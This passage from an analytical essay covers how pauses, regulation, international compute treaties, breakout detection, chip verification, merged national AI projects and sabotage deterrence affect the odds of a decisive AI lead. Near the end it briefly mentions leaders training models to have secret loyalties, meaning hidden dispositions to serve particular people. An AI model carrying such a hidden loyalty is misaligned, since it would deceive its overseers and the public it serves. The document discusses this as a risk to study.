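These pauses are short enough for a leading company to survive. Some critics want the leader to stop entirely and warn the public, whatever its rivals do. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, objects that trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take bigger risks. Decker argues that precautions are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford them. The August figures put Google almost seven months behind and Moonshot, in China, slightly ahead of Google, so Anthropic and OpenAI would probably lose their lead within a year if they both stopped.

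Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a reversible pause in which a company stops capability research, moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes if others don't follow. This limits the loss to roughly the length of the pause plus any time the company needs to restart. The hard part is deciding when the pause has failed, because companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, and Irving notes that they seldom act on such evidence.

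*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) argues that a company's plan to keep a lead and spend it on safety amounts to the same thing as an open bid for dominance, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys accelerate to stay ahead of the bad ones. The plan works only if the company builds up a large private lead at the most dangerous moment, so it raises the probability of a decisive lead even if the company means to use that lead only for safety work.

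### Does regulation forfeit the lead?

American politicians and companies often argue that safety rules would let China win the AI race. They say that audits take up money and engineers' time, that approvals take months in a field that changes monthly, and that founders and investors leave for countries with fewer rules. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it never became law.

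In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules would have slowed development a lot, and arriving first adds more security than unregulated AI takes away.

Abiri's evidence against a lasting lead is how quickly capabilities spread. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in user ratings fell from 9.3% to 1.7% between January 2024 and February 2025, although America had about ten times the computing infrastructure. The cost of running models also fell 280-fold in two years. Epoch's index shows a steadier lead than the user ratings do, but that also supports Abiri's point if compute and copying pull the lead back towards the same level. Any gain from deregulation would then be temporary, as would any loss from a pause. The exception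 is again the period in which AI improves itself, when even a brief advantage might grow.

Abiri's evidence that rules slow companies only slightly is more mixed. A British scheme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision cut the time to authorisation by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 to 9.9 months after reforms that included charging companies fees. Both examples show that regulators can work faster, but not that a regulated company is faster than an unregulated one. The latter comparison is the relevant one for AI companies, which face few binding rules today.

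The closest case to frontier AI is Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, which the company had to hold back for about six months in 2023 while Chinese regulators completed a security assessment. Abiri cites the delay to show that Chinese developers face rules too, and adds that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standard. Six months is as long as the whole American lead, so an unprepared regulator could use up that lead. The faster approvals are evidence that a prepared regulator can avoid this, so the trial runs that the AI Futures Project recommends could matter as much as the choice of rule.

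Abiri answers the third assumption by arguing that racing without safeguards spreads dangerous capabilities to the country's enemies. Easy access to AI already helps with propaganda and fraud, and might soon help with biological weapons. If rivals get the same capability a few months later, the leader loses its advantage but still faces the new threat. This is a good reply to someone who values the lead for general security. It is weaker against someone who thinks a few months at the right time could be decisive, because that person expects the leader to act before the capability spreads.

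### Do rules entrench the largest companies?

Compliance costs burden small companies more because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules have this effect, and gives the example of American banking after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year, 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering mortgages or credit lines.

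*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) measured how the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected concentration among the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. For the market as a whole, both changes had faded by the end of the year, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

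*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store. It found that the regulation also drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared.

Frontier AI differs from these markets in who has to comply. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whereas Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies far behind the frontier. Small developers would then gain on large ones until they reached the threshold. A rule reserving a minimum share of compute would also take more from larger companies. An audit has a fixed cost, but a company that can train a frontier model can usually afford it.

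The European studies also measured market shares and the number of products, not capability. A decisive lead depends mostly on the gap between the first- and second-place companies, and rules that eliminated the tenth-largest AI company would barely change that gap. Over several years, such rules could still affect it by removing a future challenger, or by sending more customers to the leading companies, which would give them more money for chips. Business customers might choose a large AI supplier to reduce their legal risk, much as websites seem to have done under the GDPR.

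Rules that depend on officials' judgement could change the gap between the leading developers much faster than compliance costs do. The AI Futures Project warns that a hostile or corrupt government could use risk assessments to punish one company and favour another, while a uniform limit on compute is harder to abuse. When Anthropic and OpenAI are only weeks apart, a regulator can decide which of them leads by delaying one company's model for three months.

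## International limits on AI development

A country that slows only its own developers gives its rivals a chance to catch up. An international agreement is meant to avoid this by slowing everyone. Its effect on the odds of a decisive lead depends on how it changes the gap between leader and follower, and on how much a party could gain by violating the agreement.

### Caps, freezes and shared research

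A common cap on capability lets followers keep working until they reach it, so they can catch up with a leader that has stopped there. A freeze preserves the lead because every developer stays where it is. *AI breakout time*, an essay written ahead of the US-China summit of September 2026, treats the two as ways to define the same pause, despite this difference. A third kind of agreement makes developers publish their research, which removes the leader's advantage in methods but not in chips.

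The rough model of compute and copying gives an idea of the differences. Suppose the United States starts 6.5 months ahead with seven times China's compute, and an agreement lasts two years. Both sides then return to full speed, and China copies at the present rate.

| Agreement | American lead when it ends | American lead a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Common cap at the present American level | 0 | 4.4 months |
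| Shared research, with compute almost evened out | 0 | 1.7 months |

The last row assumes that the United States has only 1.75 times China's compute. If it kept a much larger share of the chips, it could still use the shared methods to train bigger models than China, so its lead would not quite fall to zero.

If the agreement ends just before AI takes over AI research, there may not be a year left to rebuild a lead. A freeze then gives the leader back its old advantage when it is most valuable, so a follower has good reason to refuse one. A common cap starts the two sides level, which lowers the leader's odds of a decisive lead and raises the follower's, so the leader is the one with reason to refuse.

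### How a breakout works

A breakout is a party's attempt to gain a lead, either in secret or after leaving the agreement. A secret breakout needs either compute hidden from inspectors or declared compute diverted to forbidden research. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which countries could declare. But smuggled chips may have made up a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. Kokotajlo worries that even the Chinese government may not know where they all are, and so could not prove compliance. He would either enforce the chip controls properly or repeal them.

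A small amount of compute makes a breakout slow. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a secret project with a fraction s of the compute that an open project would have used needs:

months in secret = months in the open / √s

Suppose an open project would need one year to reach some dangerous level. A secret project with a quarter of the compute would need two years, and one with 1% would need ten years.

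The project also has to stay hidden all that time. If inspectors have the same chance d of finding it each month, it escapes for n months with probability:

(1 − d)^n

| Length of the project | Escapes if monthly detection is 5% | Escapes if monthly detection is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 53% |
| 12 months | 54% | 28% |
| 24 months | 29% | 8% |
| 60 months | 5% | 0.2% |

Detecting the project helps only if the other parties still have time to respond. If they need six months to restart their own research or force the cheater to stop, they must find a 24-month project within its first 18 months. The chance that they fail is 40% if they have a 5% chance of detecting it each month, and 15% if the monthly chance is 10%.

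The formula also assumes that inspectors get a new chance to find the project every month. If there is a one-in-five chance that the project is somewhere they can't look, the chance that it goes undetected rises from 15% to 32%, and more frequent visits to known sites would do little to help find it there.

The risk from breakout is the chance that someone attempts it, multiplied by the chance that the others don't stop it in time and the chance that the resulting lead is decisive. With illustrative values of 30%, 15% and 50%, the risk is about 2%. The collapse of the agreement is a separate risk, which chips can make worse.

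### Plan A and the chips that pile up

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is Plan A in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume five years later. The group recommends this plan but does not forecast it, and gives something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

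In the plan hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its compute. The whole world then stops new training runs, probably by limiting data centres to inference, which means running finished models for users. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, while serving a user needs far fewer. Inspectors could therefore enforce this limit by restricting the connections between groups of chips, without judging what each company is working on.

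After long negotiations, training resumes under what the group calls total research transparency. Companies publish their algorithms and the logs of their research clusters, though customers' conversations stay private. This lets trailing companies catch up and speeds up the detection of cheating. Kokotajlo points out that a company audited monthly has a month to cheat between audits, whereas rivals and academics could read public logs as they appeared.

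But companies keep building data centres throughout, and if the deal collapses they can put all that compute into a race. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. (With the square-root rule, it would take five weeks in 2033 and about four days in 2040.)

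Even a tiny head start could then be decisive. A one-week lead is 2% of an intelligence explosion that lasts a year, but half of one that lasts two weeks. Developers would have a stock of published algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous to use, and a cheater could adopt these at once. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to try, and knowing this about the others would give each a reason to go first.

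The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal. If the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the compute they had before it. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Another is to build data centres where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. In the project's scenario, the US builds data centres in Mongolia and China builds them in Canada.

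Forethought doubts that this would work. A cheater might finish its intelligence explosion before anyone detected it, or copy the resulting model elsewhere before losing its chips. It might defend the data centres or secretly disable the switches. Above all, the victim might decide not to retaliate. Fear of retaliation can deter a nuclear first strike, but here it could deter the victim from punishing the cheater, since the victim would lose its own data centres in return. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might be most of the economy, to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding.

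China would have a further reason not to retaliate. Plan A projects that in 2040 the United States would have 35% of world compute and China 20%, or 1.75 times as much for the United States. If both lost the new data centres and went back to the pre-deal chips they had kept in storage, the United States would have 10 times as much as China. A Chinese government that feared an American victory more than runaway AI would therefore hurt its own chances by retaliating.

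Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would be a huge sacrifice and thinks it should be, since nobody should do it over a tariff dispute. He argues that other countries would make that sacrifice if they expected a breakout to end in their conquest. If they were only mildly worried, they might let the breakout go ahead, which he still considers better than today's race. His argument is more convincing for an obvious breakout than for an ambiguous one, where a few days of hesitation could decide the outcome.

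Forethought would start with the opposite approach, banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If the agreement collapsed, the result would be less explosive because new data centres take a long time to build. Governments could also switch to building chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy existing ones would be hard. Kokotajlo calls this very reasonable but prefers his own version, partly because algorithmic discoveries can't be undone. Bigger models of a familiar kind also seem safer to him than new designs.

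### Gan's clock

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models detection and accumulating compute together. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind both pause their capability research. If the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Because compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, catching up takes 8.6 months if the follower starts cheating after a year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two. The leader has only that long to detect the cheating and restart its own research before the follower catches up.

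Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other doesn't respond in time. A cheater caught in time falls back to the race payoff of 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if:

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

Here m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would detect cheating, and w is the number of months available to respond. If w is 12, a rate of 0.032 is enough, which means one detection every 31 months on average.

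At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, a country would rather race than pay for a monitoring rate above 0.056. Deterrence becomes too expensive once the response window falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even at the start. At the original price, a verified commitment by both sides to the same safety research would extend the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

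At the minimum rate, this kind of deterrence still leaves a breakout with a 68% chance of success. The 32% chance of failure is enough to deter a government with these payoffs, so the agreement holds, but a government that values victory more, or misjudges the odds, might attempt a breakout and would probably succeed. Reducing the chance of success to 10% with a 12-month window would require a rate of 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for.

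The dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on the assumption that the leader loses decisively as soon as the follower overtakes it during the pause. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader. But a leader that restarts only when the pause ends still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. The temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it immediately, for instance in a war.

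Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, but its compute grows more slowly, by about 1.6 times a year compared with four times. Gan's example reaches its limit when compute has grown about ninefold, which would take almost five years at Plan A's pace. Limiting chip production could therefore extend an agreement even more than halving the cost of monitoring. But Plan A also deliberately makes the countries more equal. Gan finds that a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and that deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

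### A stricter treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, published a stricter draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, far fewer than OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored facilities.

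Because the threshold for clusters is low, the treaty can leave very small users alone without giving them an easy way around the limit. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, while 100,000 would take seven hours.

MIRI's treaty would set the limit on new training runs below what today's leading models needed, so a follower couldn't legally catch up to them through training. The treaty would thus work more like a freeze than a common cap. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. If that ban worked, it would prevent the buildup of dangerous published algorithms that Forethought fears under Plan A.

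MIRI's proposed treaty would require governments to police what scientists study, which is much harder to check than what large data centres do. MIRI accepts that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Plan A, by contrast, lets the economy grow very quickly, which gives governments more reason to join but also more to lose if they have to destroy the data centres.

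### What inspectors can check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that an agreement's controls must cover everyone with enough computing capacity to break the agreement. Governments therefore have to keep people from acquiring chips outside the controls, find the chips that are already outside them, and prevent misuse of the chips inside them. The methods for these tasks are at different stages of development.

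Counting and locating large clusters is feasible now. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference as things inspectors could verify immediately or soon. Satellite images can reveal large construction projects that a country hasn't declared, but they can't show what the chips inside a building are computing. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends these images as one independent check among several.

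Engineers are still developing ways to check that. The leading idea is to use a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator commits to a record it can't later change, and computers with no outside connection examine random samples of it. Sampling reduces the amount of checking needed. If 1% of the recorded work is forbidden, checking 300 random pieces will find at least one forbidden piece 95% of the time.

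The hardware for verifying limits on AI development isn't ready. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open questions, such as whether the optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether manufacturers can produce secure taps for heavy traffic quickly enough. Cankaya wants developers to start by demonstrating that they can convert existing equipment to inference only. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that government and industry form a consortium to build prototypes and a fully verifiable data centre. Cost may be a smaller obstacle than time. According to the summary of Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

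Even perfect network taps on declared clusters would not reveal a secret data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford design for recording a cluster's traffic for later audits, explicitly excludes undeclared compute. Finding undeclared compute depends on chip tracking, satellites, whistleblowers and spies, and it gets harder if AI needs less compute over time. If software progress remained equivalent to a doubling of compute every six months, then after three years a hidden 1% of today's compute could do what 64% of it can do now.

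That is the main drawback of letting software improve while restricting chips. Forethought suggests reducing it with better security and with algorithms that work well only on very large clusters. Under Plan A, most progress is instead meant to come from more compute, which secret projects don't have, but this also makes a collapse very dangerous.

### Would a cheater win?

Sceptics argue that whoever breaks a treaty gains the lead. A treaty that only one side obeys amounts to a unilateral moratorium, except that the side obeying it doesn't know the other has broken it. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited Alibaba's plan to develop superintelligence as evidence.

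The size of the lead produced by cheating depends on which country cheats. Suppose both countries freeze for two years and China secretly puts all its present compute, a seventh of America's, into AI research. In the rough model, China would catch up in about ten months and end the freeze about five months ahead. If the United States secretly used the same number of chips, its lead would grow by nine months, to almost 16. Hiding that many chips would be extremely difficult for either country. But the comparison suggests that a treaty has to restrain the leader at least as firmly as the follower, although American sceptics mostly worry about Chinese cheating.

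Kokotajlo argues that anyone who fears small secret projects under an agreement should also be very worried about a world without one. If a secret project with 1% of an open project's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, then by the square-root rule the open project could do it in under two and a half months. But this argument assumes that both projects start with the same algorithms. A secret project late in the treaty could use years of published research, and so might succeed with less compute than it would need today.

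A sceptic can also prefer a race that the United States would probably win to a treaty that makes the countries equal. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but shares part of this concern. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have caught up in algorithms and almost caught up in chips, and its industrial strength might then let it dominate. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance.

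The same features should make the deal attractive to Beijing. Kokotajlo expects China to want an agreement once it realises it can't catch up, and thinks the United States is more likely to refuse because it is ahead. He now believes the scenario should have started with domestic American regulation, followed by an offer to China to match it. This wouldn't need Chinese consent at the beginning, but it would reduce the American lead before negotiations started.

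### Where diplomacy stands

No government had agreed to limits of this kind by early December 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their September summit to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence but did not go into a definition, which any cap on it would need. The United States had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting. The two leaders still disagree, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows.

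The most specific result concerned weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The commitment would also be unusually hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that considers many AI agreements workable, warns of severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The commitment doesn't restrict research or compute, so it doesn't change the race for better models.

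Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). His proposed Manchester Compact, which he plans to pursue during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). These terms would not cap compute or capability, but the independent checks could slow the leading companies if they had to pass them before training or using a model. Incident reports could also show rivals earlier what the leader's private systems can do.

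## Combining developers into one project and the response of rivals

Without an international limit on the speed of AI development, a government can try to lengthen its country's lead by merging the country's AI developers into one project. The combined project has more chips and staff than any single company had, so it may pull further ahead of other countries. The merger also ends competition inside the country, so one organisation holds the whole lead.

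That second change can happen without any new research. On Epoch's scores from early August 2026, Anthropic was about three weeks ahead of OpenAI and 4.4 months ahead of Moonshot, its closest Chinese rival. If the two American companies had merged that month, the leading project's lead over its nearest competitor would have grown from about three weeks to more than four months, while America's lead over China stayed the same.

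### What three companies gain by becoming one

Suppose three American companies with equal compute merge. The new project has three times the compute each company had, but it works less than three times as fast, because researchers run the most promising experiments first and many later ones have to wait for earlier results. Under Gan's square-root rule, the project works about 1.7 (√3) times as fast as one company did. The rule is an assumption, so the numbers that follow are only illustrative.

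The rough model of compute and copying then gives the eventual American lead over China. In the model, America starts 6.5 months ahead with seven times as much compute as China, and China's chips are also split equally among three companies.

| Arrangement | American lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Calendar months the American leader needs to cover that distance |
|---|---|---|
| No mergers | 6.5 | 6.5 |
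| American companies merge | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| Both countries merge their companies | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| American companies merge and copying halves | 28.3 | 16.3 |

If China merges its companies too, the lead returns to its original length in calendar months, but 1.7 times as much progress now happens each month. China could gain even more than the table shows if its chips start out more scattered than America's, and the AI Futures Project's figures on pooled Chinese chips are some evidence that they do.

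Halving the rate of copying adds far more calendar months to the lead than pooling does. A merged project might slow copying somewhat without trying to, because it has no domestic competitor to take its customers and so has less reason to sell its best models.

The merged project would be slower than the companies it replaced if bureaucracy reduced its speed by more than 42%. Merging also gives up the benefit of three separate attempts. If each company's yearly progress varied independently with a standard deviation of two months, the best of the three would finish about 1.7 months ahead of a typical one. The merged project's extra compute adds almost nine months of progress a year, much more than that loss, but separate attempts would matter more if the next advance depended on an unusual idea that a single management might reject.

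### Who gets the lead under each design

In a national project, the American government takes control of frontier AI development. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the government might not have to nationalise any companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make companies accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential supplies. It could effectively ban large training runs elsewhere by claiming most of the available compute, although lawyers dispute whether the act allows this without involving Congress or the courts.

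Combining American developers into one project raises the American government's chance of a decisive lead and lowers China's, unless China's response cancels the gain. Each American company's own chance of one falls to almost zero. Allies would also be worse off, because they would depend on a project they don't control.

An allied partnership would share the project among friendly governments and companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes one led by the United States and compares it with private and national projects on seven properties. Belfield ranks the allied version first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a hostile race, second for security and last for feasibility. These ranks are one person's judgement. A stronger argument for an allied project is that the machines and factories that make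 advanced chips are largely in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. These countries could slow an American project by withholding supplies, and could speed up one they belonged to.

The bloc's odds of a decisive lead therefore rise, probably by more than America's would if it acted alone, and China's odds fall. The American government should also be less likely to dominate its own allies, because they would see more of what it was doing and could withdraw. This protection is limited, since Belfield expects the American government to consult its partners but make the final decisions itself.

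Belfield also thought clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and that this cost would push governments towards sharing. That pressure looks weaker now, because Chan's figures show that American technology companies already plan to spend on that scale by themselves.

The third possibility is a joint project that includes rivals. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought examines how governments could build AGI together and tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable. One model it discusses is Intelsat, the international consortium that ran communications satellites from the 1960s. A project on this model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, with voting rules meant to make a US-led coalition workable. If that coalition left China out, it would affect the lead much as Belfield's partnership would.

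If China joined and had equal access to the models, neither country could lead the other in models while the project lasted, so both countries' odds of a decisive lead would fall. The project would have almost no competition, so its voting rules and the physical location of its chips would be very important. If the partners fell out and each left with the same models and its own chips, the United States would be 4.4 months ahead a year later in the rough model, the same lead it would have after a common cap expired.

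### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western developers into one project would probably do more harm than good. It accepts that pooling compute would speed up American research, but argues that other effects could cancel the gain. In response, China might centralise faster and more efficiently than the United States, try harder to steal the models, or blockade Taiwan.

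A longer American lead could in principle make the race calmer, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage without being overtaken. But a government that had merged its companies to beat China would find it politically hard to stop when it was close to winning, so the merger would produce the lead without the caution that was supposed to justify it.

A single project has fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection, but it's also a more valuable target, so attacks would probably be more serious and start earlier. Forethought adds that some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings, so a big enough project could be easier to penetrate than several small ones. Governments could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, which would provide much of a single project's security advantage without a merger.

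Forethought bases its overall judgement mainly on the concentration of power. When several companies compete, each has experts who can recognise and expose another's misconduct, and each must sell good models to keep its customers, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would lack both checks, and its leaders could more easily train models to have secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve particular people). They would also work closely with the government that was supposed to supervise them.

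Combining developers into one national project might reduce the lead that a small group needs to seize power at home, even if the country's own lead didn't grow. A company that wants to dominate its country has to overcome the government, and probably rival companies with models a few weeks behind its own. A faction in charge of a national project would already have the state's resources and no domestic competitor. It could therefore need a far smaller lead to seize power at home than would be needed to dominate China.

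A combined project can include some safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block new training runs, along with a channel for staff to dispute safety decisions. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. It warns, though, that such rules are a less reliable check than competition, because a government can drop them when they become inconvenient, while a company can't simply choose to have no competitors.

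Forethought proposes a rule that directly limits the lead of a developer that hasn't merged with anyone. The leading developer would have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If chips and algorithms each double effective compute every six months, the total grows 16-fold a year, and a tenfold gap is about ten months. That is longer than the gaps between the leading American companies, so the rule would hardly matter at first. If AI research sped up until effective compute grew tenfold in a month, rivals would be at most about a month behind, plus the time the sale took. The permitted lead would therefore get shorter just when a short lead became more dangerous, but the rule would still allow a tenfold gap in effective compute.

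### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rivals may act before they see how a merged project uses its lead. According to Belfield, an adversary that can't win the race has three options: accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating action to stop it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. An American project openly aiming to get there first might change that.

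*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on the third option. It calls this policy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and because every state expects this, none tries. Rivals would have reason to act even if they trusted the leader's intentions, because the leader might lose control of its AI. The paper presents MAIM partly as a forecast of how states will behave and partly as an arrangement that they should make more stable.

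In the simple model of two rivals, MAIM raises the decisiveness threshold because a lead must also survive attack. If a rival can set the leader back by *D* months while continuing its own work, the leader needs a lead of roughly *a* + *D* months instead of *a*. The same applies to the follower's threshold, *b*, so a credible threat on both sides lowers both countries' odds of a decisive lead. If the threat deters the leader from trying at all, the expected lead, *μ*, may fall too.

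In the earlier example, merging three American companies raised the lead from 6.5 to 14.1 months of progress. If sabotage then stopped the merged project for six months while China kept working, the lead would fall to about 6.2 months, slightly less than before the merger. So a merger that provoked such an attack could leave the United States no further ahead.

If a follower sabotages the leader's project, the leader can sabotage the follower's in return. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) reports that in role-playing exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly. If each loses the same amount of progress, the gap between them hardly changes. The threat of sabotage therefore makes a decisive lead less likely only if the leader loses more from sabotage than the follower does, or if fear of it makes the leader hold back.

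### What the threat needs in order to work

MAIM can work only if states can see what their rivals are doing, the projects remain vulnerable, and everyone knows roughly what would trigger an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think current conditions are favourable because frontier AI depends on enormous, expensive data centres that are hard to hide or protect, and most companies' security is weak. Their proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously.

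The trigger for an attack is one of the weakest parts of deterrence by sabotage, because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which the leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Later events support their warning. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably, but there was no single step that a rival could have identified as the start of recursive self-improvement.

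Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. States could also clarify their limits through talks and, if those failed, through minor sabotage as a warning. This is a fair answer to the demand for an exact threshold, but it's less convincing for gradual change, because a state that has tolerated many small steps will struggle to persuade others that it won't tolerate the next.

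A second problem is that rivals may struggle to judge a project's progress from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. American officials said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them. Even METR, with inside access to Anthropic, could not measure the company's acceleration precisely, and a foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

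Poor information leads governments to attack harmless projects as well as miss real bids for dominance. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a real bid, and intelligence services identify 90% of real bids but also raise the alarm over 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of their alarms would be genuine, so a government that attacked after every alarm would hit about twice as many harmless projects as dangerous ones.

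MAIM's supporters would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs the inspections to detect. MIRI would apply the threat much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. Deterrence would then enforce limits on all advanced AI, including the harmless uses that Hendrycks and colleagues want to permit.

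The threat could also fail if a recursion produced superintelligence before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the process at months to years, which leaves time to respond. But Forethought's criticism of Plan A implies that it could take only weeks if enough chips had accumulated before the recursion began.

### Would states carry it out?

A rival must also believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that attacking a nuclear power's AI projects risks nuclear war, and that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to that of nuclear war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised similar doubts in a 2025 RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Mazarr's summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they argued that neither country could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in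 the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's research for a reason to attack. MAIM depends on striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by doing so.

If sabotage can only delay a project, the threat of it may be too weak to deter a government that thinks its survival depends on winning. MIRI expects states to end up threatening attacks on targets beyond AI. Those threats would be a stronger deterrent but also more likely to start a war.

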